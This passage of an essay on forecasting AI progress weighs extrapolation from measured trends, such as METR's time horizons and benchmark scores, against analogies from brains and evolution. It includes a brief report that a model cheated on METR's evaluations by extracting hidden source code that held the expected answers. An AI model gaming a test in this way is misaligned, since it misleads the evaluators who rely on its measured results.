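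| Bias in the direct forecast | Weight on the analogy |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3 years | 11% |
| 6 years | 24% |
| 12 years | 52% |

Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove a bias. If test tasks are easier than real work, testing a hundred more models on them will shrink the standard error but leave the bias unchanged. Even with a standard error of one year, a bias of six years would leave the analogy with 20% of the weight.

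The two forecasts' errors must also be independent. Cotra's biological anchors and a forecast from recent AI trends both depend on how fast computation grows, so a wrong guess about that growth would shift both dates in the same direction. If neither forecast is biased and the standard errors are 3 for the direct forecast and 12 for the analogy, a correlation of 0.25 between their errors reduces the best weight on the analogy to zero, because the analogy would then tend to repeat the direct forecast's errors and add larger ones of its own.

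The 12-year figure is only an illustration. Researchers have scored analogies between similar cases, but nobody has measured the typical error of an analogy between brains and AI.

### Steinhardt's weights

A forecaster without measured errors can still assign weights by judgement. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022) recommended reasoning from several sources, and he later gave each a rough weight. The sources he calls anchors are kinds of system, whereas Cotra's anchors are amounts of computation.

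| Anchor | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Current machine learning | 4 | 37% |
| Complex systems | 3 | 28% |
| Thought experiments | 2 | 19% |
| Evolution | 0.5 | 5% |
| The economy | 0.4 | 4% |
| Humans | 0.3 | 3% |
| Corporations | 0.2 | 2% |
| Biological systems | 0.2 | 2% |
| Non-human animals | 0.1 | 1% |

Steinhardt considers current machine learning a good starting point, but he gives it less than half the total weight because networks keep gaining abilities that earlier trends did not show. In experiments from 2021, for example, networks learning small problems in logic and arithmetic had memorised their training examples after 1,000 steps but got almost no new ones right. Anyone extrapolating from the first 50,000 steps would have predicted that they would keep failing, but after about 100,000 steps they suddenly began to solve new problems, and by a million steps they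 solved nearly all of them.

Steinhardt thinks thought experiments can sometimes reveal such changes in advance. In the best-known one, Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclip factories after someone asks it to make paperclips. The scenario treats the AI as a perfect optimiser and ignores most of what researchers know about real networks, so Steinhardt expects it to point to important problems but be wrong about the details.

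Complex systems, such as brains, companies, economies and ecosystems, have many interacting parts. Steinhardt thinks most forecasters overlook them. His later essay *Complex systems are hard to control* argues that neural networks are also complex systems and that standard engineering methods therefore miss some of the difficulties of controlling them.

Steinhardt gives broad classes much more weight than single examples. Humans are a single data point, and he suspects that people already rely on them without noticing. He ranks animals last because they are hard to study and because he expects future systems to be more capable than people. He gives evolution, humans, biological systems and animals about a tenth of the weight in total.

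One reader of *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* argued that humans deserve far more weight as an analogy for AI. The reader said that an AGI is a machine that thinks, which puts it in a class with humans and almost nothing else, and that people who expected AI to resemble the brain had correctly predicted the success of neural networks. Another reader replied with *adversarial examples*, images that a network misidentifies after changes too small for people to notice. A third cited an experiment in which people did better than chance at classifying adversarial images that looked like noise. Humans and neural networks are alike in some ways and different in others, so how much weight humans deserve depends on what someone wants to predict.

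Another critic made this point about the whole list and declined to give any weights without a specific question. Steinhardt agreed that his own weights would vary with the question, but he defended the list as a quick way to expose disagreements that people usually leave unstated, such as whether current systems deserve five times as much weight as thought experiments, or the reverse.

The list works well for that purpose, but a forecaster can't put its numbers into a calculation. If we treated them as precision weights, the typical error of a forecast based on evolution would be $\sqrt{4/0.5}$, or about 2.8, times that of one based on current machine learning on every question. That ratio is far too low for predicting how well a model translates letters, and nobody knows what it should be for predicting what a system far more capable than people would do.

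### Erdil's case against extrapolation

Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting how fast AI will improve at tasks it can already do to some degree. For tasks it cannot do, or does very badly, he would reason from the brain's abilities and resources, the available training data and the cost of telling a system whether it succeeded. He thinks these tasks will account for most of AI's future economic value, and that forecasters who only extrapolate will therefore badly underestimate that value.

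His examples show people mistaking the AI of their day for AI in general. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, and wrote that what computers can do ultimately depends on "the ability of a programmer to write a set of procedures or rules". Language models now do many tasks for which nobody has written such rules. He also cites Andrew Ng's 2016 table, which doesn't mention programming or mathematics.

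Erdil's most detailed example is a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise US output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the estimate roughly as follows. Language models could affect about 20% of work, measured by wages, and automation would pay for itself in 23% of that. Labour costs on those tasks would fall by 30%. Since labour is about half of the total cost, the total would fall by 15%, and the same money would buy 1/0.85, or 1.176, times as much. The gain is then

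$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.176 \approx 0.8\%$$

Erdil calls this a reasonable estimate for a technology that amounts to better language models. But the first two factors describe the AI of the early 2020s, and they could change a lot in a decade. For example, if AI could affect 60% of work and automation paid for itself in 80% of that, the same formula would give about 8%. The ten years have not passed, so Acemoglu's figure may still turn out to be right.

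Not all of these examples count against extrapolating measured trends. Frey and Osborne, Ng and Acemoglu described what AI could do at a single point in time and expected that to change slowly, but none of them projected a measured rate of improvement. Erdil's example of trend extrapolation is a 2012 exercise in which Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their fields had come towards human ability in 20 years, and concluded that the rest would take a century or more. Hanson's trend was based on experts' impressions, which are much weaker evidence than test results.

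The case for reasoning from the brain also depends on successful forecasts, and Erdil offers few. His most famous example is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI by 2029, a date still in the future. He doesn't name anyone who reasoned from the brain in 2016 to predict that AI would soon write programs.

### Testing the 10 to 20% estimate

Erdil then makes a forecast of his own. He takes the brain as proof that four things are enough to do any mental task a person can do:

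- about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run the system;
- about 10²⁴ FLOP to train it;
- as much data as a person learns from in a lifetime;
- a training algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, which an evolutionary search could find with much less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

The limit on the algorithm's size comes from the genome, and the limit on the search comes from a thermodynamic bound on how much useful computation could have happened during evolution. Erdil thinks developers already have the computation and data for most tasks but lack an algorithm as good as the brain's.

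He assumes that the computation needed to find one is *log-uniform*, which means that every tenfold increase between what developers have already spent and 10⁴⁵ FLOP is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. By early 2025 they had probably spent between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP in total, and he expected that to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, or three tenfold steps. If the starting point is $10^s$, the probability of success by 2030 is

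$$P = \frac{3}{45 - s}$$

This gives 20% if $s$ is 30 and 16% if it is 26. Erdil halved the 20% to 10% to allow for errors in the model. He thought the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running the system.

The result depends less on the upper limit than on the assumption that every tenfold step is equally likely. If we replace 10⁴⁵ with 10⁴¹, the figure in Cotra's evolution anchor, and keep $s$ at 30, the probability rises from 20% to 27%. Engineers search more cleverly than natural selection, so the early steps may be the most promising. If the probability of success falls in a straight line from its highest value at 10³⁰ FLOP to zero at 10⁴⁵, the first three steps contain 36% of the total. If it rises in a straight line instead, because an algorithm good enough to succeed in the early steps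 is hard to find, they contain only 4%.

We can also apply the method to the past. Suppose, for illustration, that developers had used 10¹⁸ FLOP by 2012, about twice what it took to train AlexNet. The same assumption would have given a 30% to 44% chance of human-level AI by 2025. It did not arrive, but events with those odds often fail to happen, so this is only weak evidence against the method.

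The brain therefore sets an upper limit on the search, but the estimate comes mostly from an assumption about everything below that limit. Even the thousandfold growth is a projection of the kind of trend Erdil warns against relying on alone. His 10 to 20% is a reasonable way to express ignorance, and it rebuts the claim that human-level AI by 2030 is out of the question. But forecasters shouldn't prefer it to a measured trend where one exists.

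### How forecasts from measured trends did

Since 2025, METR's time horizon has been the main measured trend in AI forecasting. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Its appeal is that it puts easy and hard tests on a common scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that someone following speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the 2015 scores, but could not have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

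Even with a common scale, the forecaster has to choose which part of the past to extend. In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for different parts of its series. The best model in that update, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. The table extends each trend from there to September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

| Period behind the trend | Doubling time | Horizon predicted for September 2026 |
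|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 14 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 49 hours |

METR's November result for systems such as Astra was about 40 hours, or one working week. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but the trend from the shortest and most recent period came closest. *METR time horizons now 10x year* had predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November, since the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports is still a tenfold increase each year.

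People who knew these data well also guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon at year's end would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of exceeding roughly 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative. In an informal poll, ten METR staff members gave an average probability of 29% that the horizon would pass 32 hours in 2026.

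Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research seem to have been too low as well. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). The cause is still disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

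The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction. Naam reports that its original scenario had AI systems by now completing software tasks several months long, on a scale like METR's. That would have required the time horizon to double faster than METR had measured over any period. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both worked from METR's data, but this direct evidence did not settle whether doubling would stay nearly steady, as she expected, or speed up, as in the scenario.

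### From near zero to saturation

Scores on individual benchmarks have risen much more abruptly than the time horizon. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 14 months later that the new model scored 98% on a corrected version.

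A score near zero is almost no help in predicting when it will rise. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to solve a puzzle. If it gets each step right 60% of the time, it solves 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, of the puzzles. At 90%, it solves 35%. Early improvement barely changes the puzzle score, but a test of single steps would have shown it.

ARC-AGI-3 went through a similar change in six months. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported a best score of 0.5% for March 2026 and 30% for late July. A forecaster had no trend to extend in March, but by late July she had two points. A straight line through them would have predicted about 40% for early September, and an S-shaped curve, which suits a score capped at 100%, about 65%. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software. This calculation is easier with hindsight, but it supports Erdil's division of labour, because extrapolation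 was not useful while the score was near zero and became useful within months of the first real progress.

It also shows that extrapolation can work for only a short period. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own context-management software, so that set-up can't measure improvement in later models. According to Live Science, ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the puzzles are closed environments that respond predictably.

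### Where the measurements reached their ceiling

METR's time horizon had the same problem in early 2026. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Its January suite had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, a gap of more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

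In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The time horizon METR calculated for the model depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

METR added much longer tasks to its November suite and could follow the trend again. But the models did worse on tasks without a clear right answer. Newsroom America reported that they failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are close to Erdil's category of things AI does badly, and the time horizon for software is little help in predicting when models will get better at them.

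Witkin thinks the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He cites differences that METR acknowledges between its tasks and real ones. For example, none of the original tasks requires working with other people or agents, and a single mistake has serious consequences in only a few. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

Naam has tried to measure the resulting bias. He estimates the horizon on real research tasks, at 80% success, at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, and says estimates on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, the horizon on real work would lag behind the test horizon by about a year and a half at the current pace, or by three years if the horizon doubled every seven months. With the illustrative standard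 errors of 3 and 12 years, a three-year bias would raise the weight on an analogy only from 6% to 11%.

The lag would be much longer if the gap is growing, as Naam believes, but his evidence for that covers only June to October and may partly reflect harder tasks. Whether or not the gap is growing, the best way to correct for the bias is to use records of real work, which are also direct evidence. A forecaster couldn't learn from brains or evolution whether the gap is 3-fold or 30-fold.

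### How far ahead does each kind of evidence help?

Small disagreements about a trend become large after a few years. A time horizon that doubles every 89 days will be about five times as long after one year as one that doubles every 196 days, about 110 times as long after three years, and about 2,500 times as long after five.

The original trend from 2025 is one example of how quickly forecast dates go wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. With a doubling time of seven months, models would have reached a horizon of a working week around March 2028, 37 months later. They reached it in September 2026, so the forecast was about 18 months too late, an error of about half the interval it covered.

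One miss does not establish a rule, but suppose a trend forecast has a standard error of half the time to the predicted event, while an analogy has a standard error of 12 years at any distance. Under precision weighting, the analogy gets less than 1% of the weight for an event two years away, 6% at six years and 20% at twelve. The two count equally only at 24 years. A forecaster who suspects that the trend is biased should shift towards the analogy sooner.

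Limits taken from biology lose less of their value over time. If the brain shows that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to run a human-level mind, as Erdil assumes, that will still be true in 2050, whatever happens to METR's trend. Some findings about current AI may also last. In *More Is Different for AI*, Steinhardt argues that well-chosen experiments on today's systems can reveal a lot about future ones, even though he expects new abilities to keep appearing. For example, researchers discovered adversarial examples in 2013, and by 2022 they had affected every kind of network he knew of.

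Steinhardt supports this with an analogy from biology. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers studied viruses that infect bacteria, and much of what they learned about genes also held for humans. A critic replied that those researchers already knew a lot about humans and could look for mechanisms that humans and the viruses shared. Aliens who had studied only bacteria might conclude that the intelligent beings on Earth reproduce by splitting in two. People who study today's AI to learn about far more capable systems are more like the aliens, because they have never seen those systems.

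Moravec's argument deserves the most weight while the household robots clear no tables. Once they clear one table in ten, and three in ten a few months later, the forecaster can start to plot their progress.
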